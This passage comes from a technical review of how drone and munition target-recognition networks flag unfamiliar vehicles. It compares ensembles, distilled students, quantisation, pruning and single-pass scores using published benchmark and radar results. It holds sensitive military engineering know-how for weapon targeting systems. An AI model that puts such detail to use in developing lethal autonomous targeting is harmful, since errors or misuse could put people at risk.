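| Dirichlet student | 0.888 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student kept about 60% of the ensemble's gain over a single network. On CIFAR-10 it kept none, although it did better than the plain student.

Other researchers have had trouble training it. When Wang and colleagues used the same settings as for their other students, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 75% with one backbone and 61% with another. The original recipe, including the changing temperature, raised these to 91% and 80%, still below the roughly 92% of a plain student. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) adapts the method to problems with many classes, but in a later comparison, given below, this version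 also lost accuracy.

### One head for each member

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, avoid assuming any particular shape for the spread. Their student has one backbone and a separate head for each ensemble member. Unlike the heads of an ordinary sub-ensemble, each one learns to copy a specific, fully trained network:

1. The developer trains the student with one head to match the ensemble's average.
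2. The developer copies that head until there is one for each member.
3. Training continues, with each head now matching its own member's predictions.

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 50 networks into one student. The student needed 13% of the ensemble's computation, which equals nearly seven passes of a single network. Each of the student's heads repeated the last block of layers and added about 12% of a pass. A student with ten heads would need about two passes in total, which still would not fit in the 3 ms that Scaleout's drone had free.

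The student labelled 89.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.3% for the ensemble and 87.3% for a Dirichlet student. But its mutual information on those images averaged 0.0074, compared with 0.1055 for the ensemble, so its heads had lost 93% of the disagreement they were supposed to copy. If the score shrinks by the same factor for every image, the ranking stays the same and so does AUROC. Tran and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much detection ability this student lost.

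Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, argue that smaller networks naturally vary less than larger ones, so the student needs an added source of variation. Their student generates simulated members:

logits of one simulated member = μ + L Z φ

For each image, the student calculates the average logits, μ, and a short list of numbers, φ. L is a fixed matrix from training, and Z is a table of random numbers. The software can draw Z many times and get a new set of logits from each draw without running the backbone again.

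Park and colleagues compared this Gaussian student with Hydra and the many-class version of the Dirichlet student. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 94.2% | 0.9% | 81.4% | 1.4% |
| Gaussian student | 93.4% | 2.8% | 79.7% | 9.5% |
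| Hydra | 93.2% | 4.2% | 77.4% | 12.7% |
| Dirichlet student | 90.9% | 2.1% | 67.6% | 7.4% |

The Gaussian student offers the best compromise, but all three students are much worse calibrated than the ensemble, especially with a hundred classes. These tests used familiar images, so they don't show how well any of the students would detect a new vehicle.

### Predicting the disagreement directly

If a recogniser only has to flag unfamiliar targets, the student network can learn one extra output that measures how much the ensemble's members disagree, instead of reproducing every member's prediction.

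Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023), in *DUDES*, did this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. For each pixel, they took the class that the ten-member ensemble predicted and calculated the standard deviation of the members' probabilities for it. In the two-class example above, this would be 0.4 when the members disagree and 0 when they agree. The student learns its labels from the true classes and its uncertainty from this second loss:

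uncertainty loss = √(average over pixels of [log(z + 1) − log(u + 1)]²)

Here z is the ensemble's standard deviation and u is the student's estimate. An earlier method by Holder and Shafique copied a standard deviation for every class, and its student labelled pixels less accurately than its teacher. Landgraf and colleagues copy only the standard deviation for the predicted class, since a system usually discards the others.

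The extra output added 257 parameters to a network of 12 million. On a desktop RTX 3090, the student took 18.5 ms per image, compared with 18.3 ms for an ordinary network and 217.1 ms for the ensemble. A target classifier built on ViT-Base would need 769 extra parameters, one for each feature plus a constant, so this method should fit within almost any time limit.

The student's average uncertainty was 0.108, close to the ensemble's 0.106, but the gap was wider for some classes, such as bicycles (0.150 for the student and 0.108 for the ensemble). The student also labelled pixels more accurately, with an average overlap of 73.8% compared with the ensemble's 71.3%, but it had started from pretrained weights and the ensemble had not. An ordinary pretrained network reached 73.7%, so distillation itself made almost no difference to labelling accuracy.

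Wang and colleagues' student predicts a range of probabilities for each class instead of a standard deviation. The three ensemble members in the earlier tractor example gave "T-72" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, so the student would learn a range of 0.10 to 0.90. For the T-72 behind smoke, the range would be only 0.55 to 0.65. The uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible for class probabilities within these ranges. Finding it requires an extra calculation for each crop, which Wang and colleagues describe as marginal for up to ten classes.

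The table gives their AUROC for detecting house numbers after training on CIFAR-10, with two backbones.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.894 | 0.936 |
| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.915 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Plain student | 0.911 | 0.940 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.909 | 0.868 |
| Range student | 0.936 | 0.967 |

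On a data-centre GPU, the range student processed the whole test set in 2.3 seconds, compared with 11.1 for the ensemble. It also detected house numbers better than the ensemble did, which is a reason for caution because it cannot have learned that extra ability from the ensemble. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for language models and attributes it to side effects of the training process or the student's structure.

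That explanation also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that enlarging the ensemble from 5 to 30 members steadily improved the ensemble's detection but produced no clear trend in the student's. The student's gain over the teacher may therefore depend on details of the set-up and disappear with other images. The house numbers used in one test are also far inputs, and the other test counted damaged pictures of familiar objects as unfamiliar, so neither test resembles the task of telling a T-62 from a T-72.

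### When the ensemble has nothing to teach

All these students learn disagreement from examples, usually the images that trained the ensemble. The ensemble's members hardly disagree on those images because they have already learned the right answers. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) notes that the members' outputs on training images are nearly identical, and that students trained on those outputs also vary little. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) makes the same point about large networks, which can label almost every training image correctly with extreme confidence.

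If the ensemble's disagreement is close to zero on all 50,000 training pictures of T-72s, BMP-2s and trucks, a student that always outputs zero would match it almost perfectly. Training on those pictures doesn't determine what the student will output for a tractor, on which the ensemble's members would disagree strongly.

Malinin and colleagues showed the result on an artificial problem with three spiral-shaped classes. The ensemble's disagreement was high far from the training points. The Dirichlet student matched this disagreement well near the spirals, but its epistemic uncertainty was wrongly low in some regions farther out.

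Park and colleagues derive a limit on the student's error that shows the same problem. If the teacher and student both change smoothly from image to image, then for a new image x:

error at x ≤ error at the nearest distillation image + C × distance to that image

The constant C depends on how quickly their outputs can change. The guarantee weakens with distance, so it is least informative about the targets that an uncertainty score is supposed to detect.

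In *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, Landgraf (2025) tested the street-scene student in simulated fog and rain without retraining it and found a measurable loss of performance.

| Conditions | Ensemble's average uncertainty | Student's average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.106 | 0.108 |
| Light fog | 0.123 | 0.120 |
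| Thick fog | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| Heaviest rain | 0.162 | 0.140 |

In thick fog, the student's uncertainty rose only about 60% as much as the ensemble's. The scenes still showed cars, roads and people, so this tested the student's response to unfamiliar conditions. The gap could be larger or smaller for a new type of vehicle.

A developer can check for this problem before training a student by measuring how much the ensemble's members disagree on the images intended for distillation. *The Professor* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, found that two teachers nearly agreed on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, but complemented each other on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. A supplier's evidence that an ensemble is diverse on ordinary photographs therefore may not apply to vehicles seen from a drone.

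### Adding images that make the ensemble disagree

The usual remedy is to distil on extra images as well as the original training images. The ensemble provides the outputs for the single network to match, so the extra images need no labels. Each source of extra images involves a different assumption about the targets the recogniser will meet.

Held-out pictures of familiar vehicles are the simplest choice. The ensemble has not memorised them, so its members disagree more than they do on the training set. Park and colleagues recommend such images because they resemble the expected test data. That is sensible if most targets will be familiar, but the student still doesn't learn from these images how the ensemble responds to new types of vehicle.

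Distilling on extra images can help the student network detect unfamiliar inputs. When Malinin and colleagues distilled their CIFAR-10 ensemble on CIFAR-100 images as well, the Dirichlet student's AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet images as unfamiliar rose from 0.888 to 0.906, close to the ensemble's 0.914. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the extra images, it rose from 0.772 to 0.805, compared with 0.817 for the ensemble. The plain student did not improve in the first case, because it learned only the ensemble's average prediction.

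This approach assumes that future targets will affect the ensemble much as the auxiliary images do. For a drone that returns video, earlier flights would be a good source of these images, since the footage comes from the right camera and terrain and may include vehicles nobody has labelled. The developer of a one-way munition would have to find similar images elsewhere.

Poorly chosen extra images can give misleading results. Malinin and colleagues also trained a network without a teacher, directly training it to give high uncertainty on the extra images. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the extra images, it detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 1.00. On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, it reached only 0.60 to 0.64, below the 0.68 of one ordinary network. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain tiny pictures in the same format, so the network had probably learned to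 recognise the format. The distilled student's scores were closer together, at 0.75 on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on LSUN, but the extra images had not improved either one.

Altering existing images avoids collecting new ones. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* describes a method that picks a random direction in one teacher's outputs and computes the small image change that moves the outputs that way. The other teachers respond somewhat differently to the altered image, which gives the students more disagreement to copy. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) found that disagreement among the teachers is not enough, since one type of perturbation spread their outputs as intended but had no significant effect on the students. Its method is therefore designed to find changes that also affect inputs on which the students are too alike.

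Perturbation relies on unfamiliar targets resembling slightly altered familiar ones. This may hold for new camouflage or added armour, but a tractor differs from a T-72 by much more than a few pixels. Landgraf suggests using held-out images or stronger image alterations to address the losses in fog and rain, where the assumption is more plausible, but has not yet tested this.

A developer could also render synthetic targets from 3D models of vehicles missing from the training set. This assumes that someone has anticipated the right types, and that the ensemble reacts to a rendered vehicle as it would to a real one. If its members disagree because of the artificial lighting, the student may learn to detect rendered images instead of unfamiliar vehicles. When good 3D models of a vehicle exist, adding it to the classifier as a new class may be better.

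Training the student on these images does not correct the teacher's errors. If every ensemble member labels a T-62 as a T-72 with 95% confidence, adding pictures of T-62s trains the student to make the same error with similar confidence.

The experiments in this section used digits, small photographs, street scenes and text. None tested a distilled recogniser on military vehicles, so a buyer should ask for results on vehicle types that the developer kept out of both the ensemble's training and the distillation.

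### Eight-bit numbers

Quantisation stores a network's weights and intermediate values as 8-bit whole numbers, usually instead of 16-bit or 32-bit ones. This saves memory and takes advantage of the chip's higher 8-bit speed rating. For each layer, the developer chooses a range and divides it into 255 steps:

stored value = round(x / step), where step = width of the range / 255

Developers normally choose the range by running sample images through the network. If the samples contain only familiar vehicles, an unfamiliar vehicle may produce values outside the range, which the software replaces with the nearest limit.

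In the earlier example with two features, T-72s clustered around (2, 0) and trucks around (−2, 0). Suppose the developer uses the range −3 to 3 because the features of familiar vehicles always fall within it.

| Vehicle | Original features | After 8-bit conversion | Distance to T-72 centre, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical T-72 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tractor | (10, 0) | (3, 0) | 8 | 1 |
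| Bulldozer | (2, 20) | (2, 3) | 20 | 3 |

The step is only 0.024, so rounding barely affects the familiar vehicles. All three labels remain "T-72", so an accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But the tractor now looks like a fairly ordinary T-72, and a distance-aware method may no longer flag it. A range of −20 to 20 would preserve both distances and still have a step of only 0.16. The developer can also keep the last layers in 16-bit numbers, which takes little extra memory or compute because those layers are small.

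Rounding matters more for a score that is usually close to zero. In the street-scene student, the average uncertainty for road pixels was 0.018. If an 8-bit output covers 0 to 1, that value is less than five steps above zero, so rounding erases small differences between familiar targets. A single uncertainty output should therefore stay in a finer format than 8 bits.

For methods that compare features with stored class averages, the developer should calculate the averages and covariance matrices from the converted network's features, because the original network's features may differ slightly from these in every image.

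### Pruning and compilation

Pruning removes weights, or whole units, that contribute little to the network's output. Developers using Jetson modules have a particular reason to prune, because the modules' highest speed ratings apply only to sparse networks.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute little, but that contribution is usually measured on the training images. Suppose one unit responds strongly to large rear wheels, which tractors have and the three vehicle types in the training set don't. Removing that unit would not change any labels in a test on familiar vehicles, but it could remove the clearest sign that a tractor is something new. Pruning can therefore cause the same feature collapse that distance-aware training tries to prevent.

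Automatic tools can make this choice layer by layer. Klein describes one called Galen, which combines pruning and quantisation, measures speed on the real processor, and searches for the best balance between speed and accuracy. A developer using such a tool for target recognition should add a third goal, the AUROC on vehicle types kept out of training. Otherwise the search may choose a faster network that is worse at detecting unfamiliar targets, because neither speed nor accuracy measures that ability.

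Compilation turns the finished network into a program for a particular chip. The compiler merges neighbouring layers, chooses the fastest version of each operation and removes anything that does not contribute to an output. Merging usually changes the results only slightly, but removal can be more serious because the compiler deletes an uncertainty head or a feature list unless the developer has marked it as an output.

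Dropout is especially easy to lose in conversion because it is normally off after training, so export tools commonly leave it out. Monte Carlo dropout then makes ten identical passes. Mutual information will be zero for every image, which a tester should notice quickly. Predictive entropy still varies from image to image and looks normal, but it is just the softmax entropy of a single pass, and the other nine passes waste computation.

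The check is to run the same crop through the converted network twice and see whether the outputs differ. They should, unless the software deliberately reuses its random numbers, in which case the ten passes within one run should differ from each other.

Distillation can avoid this problem. Landgraf trained a student network to reproduce the spread of predictions across ten dropout passes, so the student needed no dropout on board. On a desktop GPU, it took 34.5 ms per image instead of 355.5 ms. With a 50% dropout rate, its average uncertainty was lower than the teacher's, at 0.135 compared with 0.157.

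### Setting the threshold again

A student that gives lower scores than its teacher needs a different threshold, and so does a network whose scores shift during compression. AUROC may not show the shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose scores average 0.20 for familiar vehicles and 0.35 for unfamiliar ones, and both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06. A threshold of about 0.30 flags 5% of familiar vehicles. The table shows what happens if conversion moves every score by 0.03 and the developer keeps the old threshold.

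| Change in every score | AUROC | Familiar vehicles flagged | Unfamiliar vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 5% | 20% |
| Up by 0.03 | 0.96 | 13% | 9% |
| Down by 0.03 | 0.96 | 2% | 36% |

A downward shift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement to anyone who counts only false alarms. To correct it, the developer should run held-out pictures of familiar vehicles through the final compiled network on the actual module, then choose the threshold that gives the intended false-alarm rate.

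The same applies after each update. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that language models distilled from the same teacher can behave differently just because they started from different random weights. If vehicle recognisers vary in the same way, a developer who retrains between missions, as Scaleout proposes, cannot assume that the last student's threshold suits the next one. Distillation also lengthens each update, although the drone still receives only one network. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training the student took about as long as training all five members of the ensemble, which roughly doubled the total training time.

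## How much detection of unfamiliar targets is lost

A designer who replaces an ensemble with a less demanding method needs to know how many more unfamiliar vehicles will pass unflagged. The fairest measure is the ensemble's AUROC minus the substitute's, with both trained and tested on the same images. The simplest substitute, one ordinary network scored by its softmax confidence or entropy, usually loses between 0.01 and 0.03 on photographs. The loss for most other methods varies widely from study to study.

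The loss can't be calculated by subtracting one paper's figures from another's, because the same method can score very differently in different tests. DDU detected unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.913 in its developers' test, but 0.638 when another group trained a different network on the same training data.

*OpenOOD* calls an input near if only the type of object is new, and far if the style or source of the picture has clearly changed as well. A tractor filmed by the drone's own camera is therefore a near input, even though it looks little like a tank. The far inputs in these tests include house numbers and close-ups of textures, which a drone would not mistake for a vehicle. So the near results, which are worse than the far results, are probably the better guide to how well a detector would handle a real unfamiliar vehicle.

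### Five networks against one

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. Their near images came from other ImageNet classes that resemble those 200. The far images in the table are plant photographs from the iNaturalist collection. The single-network rows show results averaged over the five networks, and the last row uses the mean of the five networks' energy values.

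| Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, highest probability | 0.776 | 82% | 0.884 | 61% |
| One network, entropy | 0.782 | 82% | 0.896 | 59% |
| One network, energy | 0.760 | 83% | 0.908 | 46% |
| Five networks, predictive entropy | 0.797 | 81% | 0.911 | 57% |
| Five networks, mutual information | 0.779 | 84% | 0.820 | 90% |
| Five networks, average energy | 0.776 | 80% | 0.924 | 40% |

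With entropy as the score and a 5% false-alarm rate, a single network flags about 18 of every 100 near images. The ensemble flags about 19 but needs five times the computation. A small drone that runs the single network therefore misses about one more near image per 100, a minor loss compared with the roughly 81 that the ensemble would miss anyway.

On the plant pictures, switching the formula from entropy to energy helps more than adding networks. One network flags 41 in 100 with entropy and 54 with energy, while five networks flag 43 with entropy and 60 with energy. But energy is slightly worse than entropy on near images, so the choice depends on which kind of unfamiliar target the buyer expects.

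Mutual information did badly in this test, which doesn't fit the usual explanation of why ensembles work. It separated the tractor from the smoky T-72 in the earlier example because the ensemble members disagreed confidently. Here, most unfamiliar images left each member unsure, which limited how strongly the members could disagree and kept mutual information low. It was the best score only on ImageNet-O, whose images are chosen to make networks confidently wrong.

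Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles do better because each network makes different mistakes when it separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and averaging the scores cancels some of them. If that is right, an ensemble mostly makes an existing score steadier, and disagreement between its members is not a special sign that an image is unfamiliar.

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that an ensemble detected near images better than a single network did because it was more confident on familiar images. Its confidence on near images was almost the same as the single network's. With the single network's threshold, the ensemble would therefore raise fewer false alarms but catch hardly any more near targets. To catch more, the developer has to raise the confidence threshold below which an image is flagged.

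The ensemble's advantage seems dependable on inputs far from the training data. In *probly*'s 2026 test, averaged over three runs, an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet clearly beat a single one on plants and textures.

### Choosing a better score for one network

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on common datasets, but their main results don't include a deep ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. The table gives AUROC for five scores that need one forward pass. The CIFAR-10 columns average three training runs of a ResNet-18, while the ImageNet columns use one ResNet-50. ASH discards most of the smaller values in a late layer before calculating the energy.

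| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The best score depends on the dataset. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. On near inputs, distance to the nearest training images ranks first on CIFAR-10 but fourth on ImageNet. A recogniser with ten vehicle types has as many classes as CIFAR-10, but its crops may be closer in size and detail to ImageNet pictures, so neither dataset's results are enough to choose a score for vehicles.

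The best score on near unfamiliar images beats plain confidence by 0.026 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.022 on ImageNet. That is about as much as an ensemble gains over one network, and it adds almost no load to the onboard hardware. But someone has to know in advance which score will perform best. Zhang and colleagues tuned the adjustable methods on a separate set of unfamiliar images, and a military developer would need pictures of vehicle types held back from training to do the same.

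Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than confidence in all four columns, and on near ImageNet pictures it was only slightly better than guessing. Its results on near CIFAR-10 inputs varied by about 0.024 between training runs. The original paper's gain over softmax was on house numbers, which are far inputs. Müller and Hein's later correction for feature magnitude might close part of the gap with confidence.

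Training offers larger gains than scoring. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training picture. With ASH as the score, its near AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.782 to 0.822, and its accuracy on familiar images also improved, from 76.2% to 77.6%. The drone still makes one pass through a network of the same size. Plain confidence on an ordinary network gave 0.760, so the two changes together gained 0.062, several times the gain from five networks in Xia and Bouganis's test. (The datasets differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

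Outlier exposure, which adds unfamiliar pictures to the training set, scored even higher on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.948 for near inputs. The network may have learned something about the source of the pictures, because the added pictures and half of the near test sets all came from ImageNet, although they showed different types of object. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, the same technique raised near AUROC only from 0.833 to 0.848 and lowered far AUROC from 0.901 to 0.890.

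### Distance-aware networks in other hands

Early comparisons of uncertainty methods mostly used familiar objects in changed conditions. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) cites a large 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, in which uncertainty estimates got considerably worse under such changes. Distance-aware networks came soon afterwards, and their developers tested them mostly on unfamiliar classes.

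Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, ran both kinds of test on other groups' methods. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The first two columns give AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 pictures and house numbers. The third gives AUROC for telling the network's wrong labels from its right ones on familiar pictures damaged by noise, blur or weather effects. Times are for one image on a V100, a data-centre GPU, with ten passes for dropout.

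| Method | Near | Far | Wrong labels, damaged pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | – | – | 0.782 | 0.36 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.866 | 5.17 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.758 | 0.937 | 0.850 | – |
| DUQ | 0.766 | 0.843 | 0.773 | 0.35 ms |
| SNGP | 0.861 | 0.925 | 0.833 | 0.44 ms |
| DDU | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.49 ms |
| DCU | 0.921 | 0.992 | 0.794 | – |

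This ranking is very different from the one DDU's developers reported. In their test, the ensemble beat SNGP on CIFAR-100 by 0.010, but here it lost by 0.103. DDU fell from roughly level with the ensemble to well behind every other method. One likely reason is that these networks were less accurate. Those in the DDU paper correctly labelled about 96% of familiar pictures, while most of those that Postels and colleagues trained labelled 86 to 91%. DDU's figure for house numbers also varied by 0.073 between training runs. Any published ranking of these methods applies to the particular networks tested, and a buyer can expect the order to change on a new backbone.

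The strongest result came from DCU, which, like DDU, fits Gaussians to the features of one network. Before learning any labels, the DCU network learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture. This requires large batches and a long training schedule, but as with AugMix, the extra computation takes place on the ground, where power is less limited. DCU needs no repeated passes on board.

Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly each method enforces distance-awareness, using small networks trained on digits and clothing. For DUQ, SNGP and DDU, a stronger constraint did not reliably improve detection. They suggest this is because the constraints preserve distances between pixel values, which mean little for images. That supports the earlier doubt about how well spectral normalisation works for similar tank variants.

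The damaged-picture column matters for false alarms and wrong labels in bad weather. Ensembles and dropout did best, SNGP came next, and DDU did worse than plain softmax. DDU also did much worse than the others in a simulated driving test, in which networks had to label every pixel as the sun moved from overhead to below the horizon and rain was added. DDU's uncertainty separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.854 for softmax, 0.853 for SNGP and 0.863 for the ensemble. A drone could not use DDU's score at dusk to identify which of its labels were likely to be wrong.

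### An evidential mixture that beat five networks

*Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) presents a method that appears to outperform the ensemble with a single pass. The method extends evidential networks by predicting a separate Dirichlet distribution for each class and mixing these distributions with weights that depend on the image. Yoon and Kim compared it with five VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

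| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, house numbers (far) | AUPR, CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 92.6% | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Evidential mixture | 92.5% | 91.6 | 89.3 |

The metric is AUPR, on a scale of 0 to 100, and Yoon and Kim count familiar images as positive. They test 10,000 familiar images against either 26,032 house numbers (the far column) or 10,000 CIFAR-100 pictures (the near column), so random scores would get about 28 in the far column and 50 in the near one. The mixture's far score of 91.6 is therefore much further above chance than its near score of 89.3.

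On near inputs the result is a tie, since the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the variation between runs. The mixture's AUROC was 0.940 on house numbers and 0.875 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues got 0.880 on inputs near CIFAR-10, using plain softmax confidence and a more accurate network. Their near inputs also included TinyImageNet pictures, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that a better-trained ordinary network may do as well on near targets as a weaker network with an elaborate head.

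Yoon and Kim developed the method and ran the comparison themselves. Training the mixture depends on two additional penalties. Without them, the house-number figure fell to 79.5 and varied by 11 points between runs. For standard evidential networks, Yoon and Kim list 82.3 on house numbers and 87.1 on CIFAR-100, both below the ensemble, but those figures come from earlier papers. *probly* independently tested evidential models on ImageNet and found them among the worst at detecting far inputs, but it did not report on this mixture.

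Another experiment is more relevant to military data. Yoon and Kim cut the CIFAR-10 training set so that the rarest class had one picture for every hundred of the most common class. The mixture's AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.793 on house numbers and from 0.875 to 0.741 on CIFAR-100. The AUROC of standard evidential networks fell further, to 0.583 and 0.611. A developer with thousands of truck pictures and a few dozen of a rare launcher has the same kind of imbalance, which could reduce detection far more than moving from five networks to one.

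*Ev-YOLO* (2026) adds an evidential head to YOLOv8 Nano, the small detector that Scaleout flew. The head estimates how uncertain each box's position is, and this uncertainty was good at picking out wrong detections even in test images taken in bad weather. Vacuity and entropy worked about equally well as uncertainty scores. Detection accuracy on ordinary images dropped moderately. The test used only familiar types of object, so it provides little evidence of how the head would handle a vehicle missing from the training set.

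### Whether one larger network would do

If an ensemble's advantage is just better prediction, a designer could get it from one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They separate disagreement between members from the members' own average uncertainty, much as mutual information does. Both are higher on unusual images, and the rise in disagreement is the standard evidence that it detects novelty. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for ordinary and unusual images. Measuring disagreement therefore added almost nothing to measuring the members' own uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis's poor results with mutual information fit this finding.

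The second step compares an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. (The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.) They also improved on largely the same images, with a correlation between their per-image improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Across more than 200 existing networks, performance on ordinary images predicted performance on unusual ones in the same way for ensembles and single networks.

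All the unusual images in these main tests showed classes the networks knew, either in new collections or with added blur and noise. The tests therefore cover cases like a T-72 in fog, but not a T-62 that the network has never seen. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for a simplified kind of model with random, untrained features. Once each member has more parameters than it needs to fit the data, an ensemble quickly becomes equivalent to one model with the same total number of parameters. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The result also concerns prediction error, so it does not directly show how well ensembles flag unfamiliar targets.

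The main reply, *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023), tests unfamiliar classes. Xia and Bouganis trained two families of efficient networks on ImageNet, at five sizes each, and compared larger single networks with pairs of smaller ones. They scored images by energy and tested on two sets far from ImageNet, one of plants and one of varied everyday pictures. Larger networks usually accepted a smaller share of unfamiliar images, but in one family the extra size did not help on plants. Adding a second network of the same size reliably lowered that share.

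Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. A larger network seems able to match an ensemble's probabilities on familiar classes, but its detection of new ones improves less predictably. The question remains open for near inputs, because both of Xia and Bouganis's datasets count as far under OpenOOD's grouping. Abe and colleagues concede that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy, and that the choice may depend on the computing budget.

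A larger single network suits a small drone better than an ensemble does. When Xia and Bouganis tested how well each option rejected wrong labels on familiar classes, larger single networks did slightly better at low levels of computation and ensembles did better at high levels. A drone with 3 ms to spare is at the low end, while an armoured vehicle with a Thor module might be at the high end unless it has to process video from six cameras.

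The same study timed a Packed-Ensemble, which runs several narrow members side by side. With four members, it used 2.3 times the operations of one ResNet-50, more than two separate networks would use. It took 1.7 times as long as the single network on a server CPU and 2.5 times as long per image on a V100. At a 5% error rate, it could accept 53.7% of familiar images, slightly fewer than the single network (54.2%) and fewer than two separate networks (57.5%).

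### Radar vehicles, ships and small drones

Results on photographs of pets and plants are weak evidence of how a weapon's recogniser will perform. The closest military test of this problem is in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2022), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In each of 250 runs, Inkawhich trained a classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, picked at random, and used the other three as unfamiliar targets.

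The backbone learned from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier on top then learned the seven types from at most 25 labelled images of each. One version of the classifier trained only on those labelled images, while the other also used outlier exposure, which taught it to give all seven types equal probability on the unlabelled images. Both need one forward pass and use softmax confidence as the score. The table gives AUROC with 25 labelled images per type.

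| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated radar targets, road background | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated radar targets, grass background | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

With ordinary training, the inputs least like a vehicle were the hardest to detect as unfamiliar. The classifier was usually more confident about random noise than about the vehicles it was trained on. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. A developer can't assume that a classifier that detects unfamiliar tanks will also detect inputs that look nothing like a vehicle.

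Outlier exposure fixed the far cases almost completely and adds no onboard computation. For held-back vehicles, it raised AUROC by only 0.023, close to the gain from using five networks on near photographs. More training pictures helped much more. With outlier exposure, AUROC on held-back vehicles rose from 0.560 with one picture per type to 0.672 with five, 0.762 with ten and 0.840 with 25. The increase of 0.168 from five labelled pictures to 25 was larger than the gain from any change of method in this test on near targets.

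A change of viewing angle undid much of the benefit. Inkawhich trained on radar images taken from 17 degrees above the horizon and tested at 15. When the familiar vehicles were shown at 30 degrees instead, their scores overlapped heavily with those of the vehicle types held back from training. A threshold strict enough to flag the new types would therefore also flag most familiar vehicles at the new angle. A drone's viewing angle changes in this way when it dives towards a target.

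In the military studies described earlier, plain softmax confidence, which takes little compute, ranged from very good on the vehicles in Safaei and colleagues' study to worse than guessing on one set of tankers in Awais and colleagues' study. That spread is more than ten times the usual difference in detection between a single network and an ensemble of five. All of these results are for single networks, so they don't show how much an ensemble would have added.

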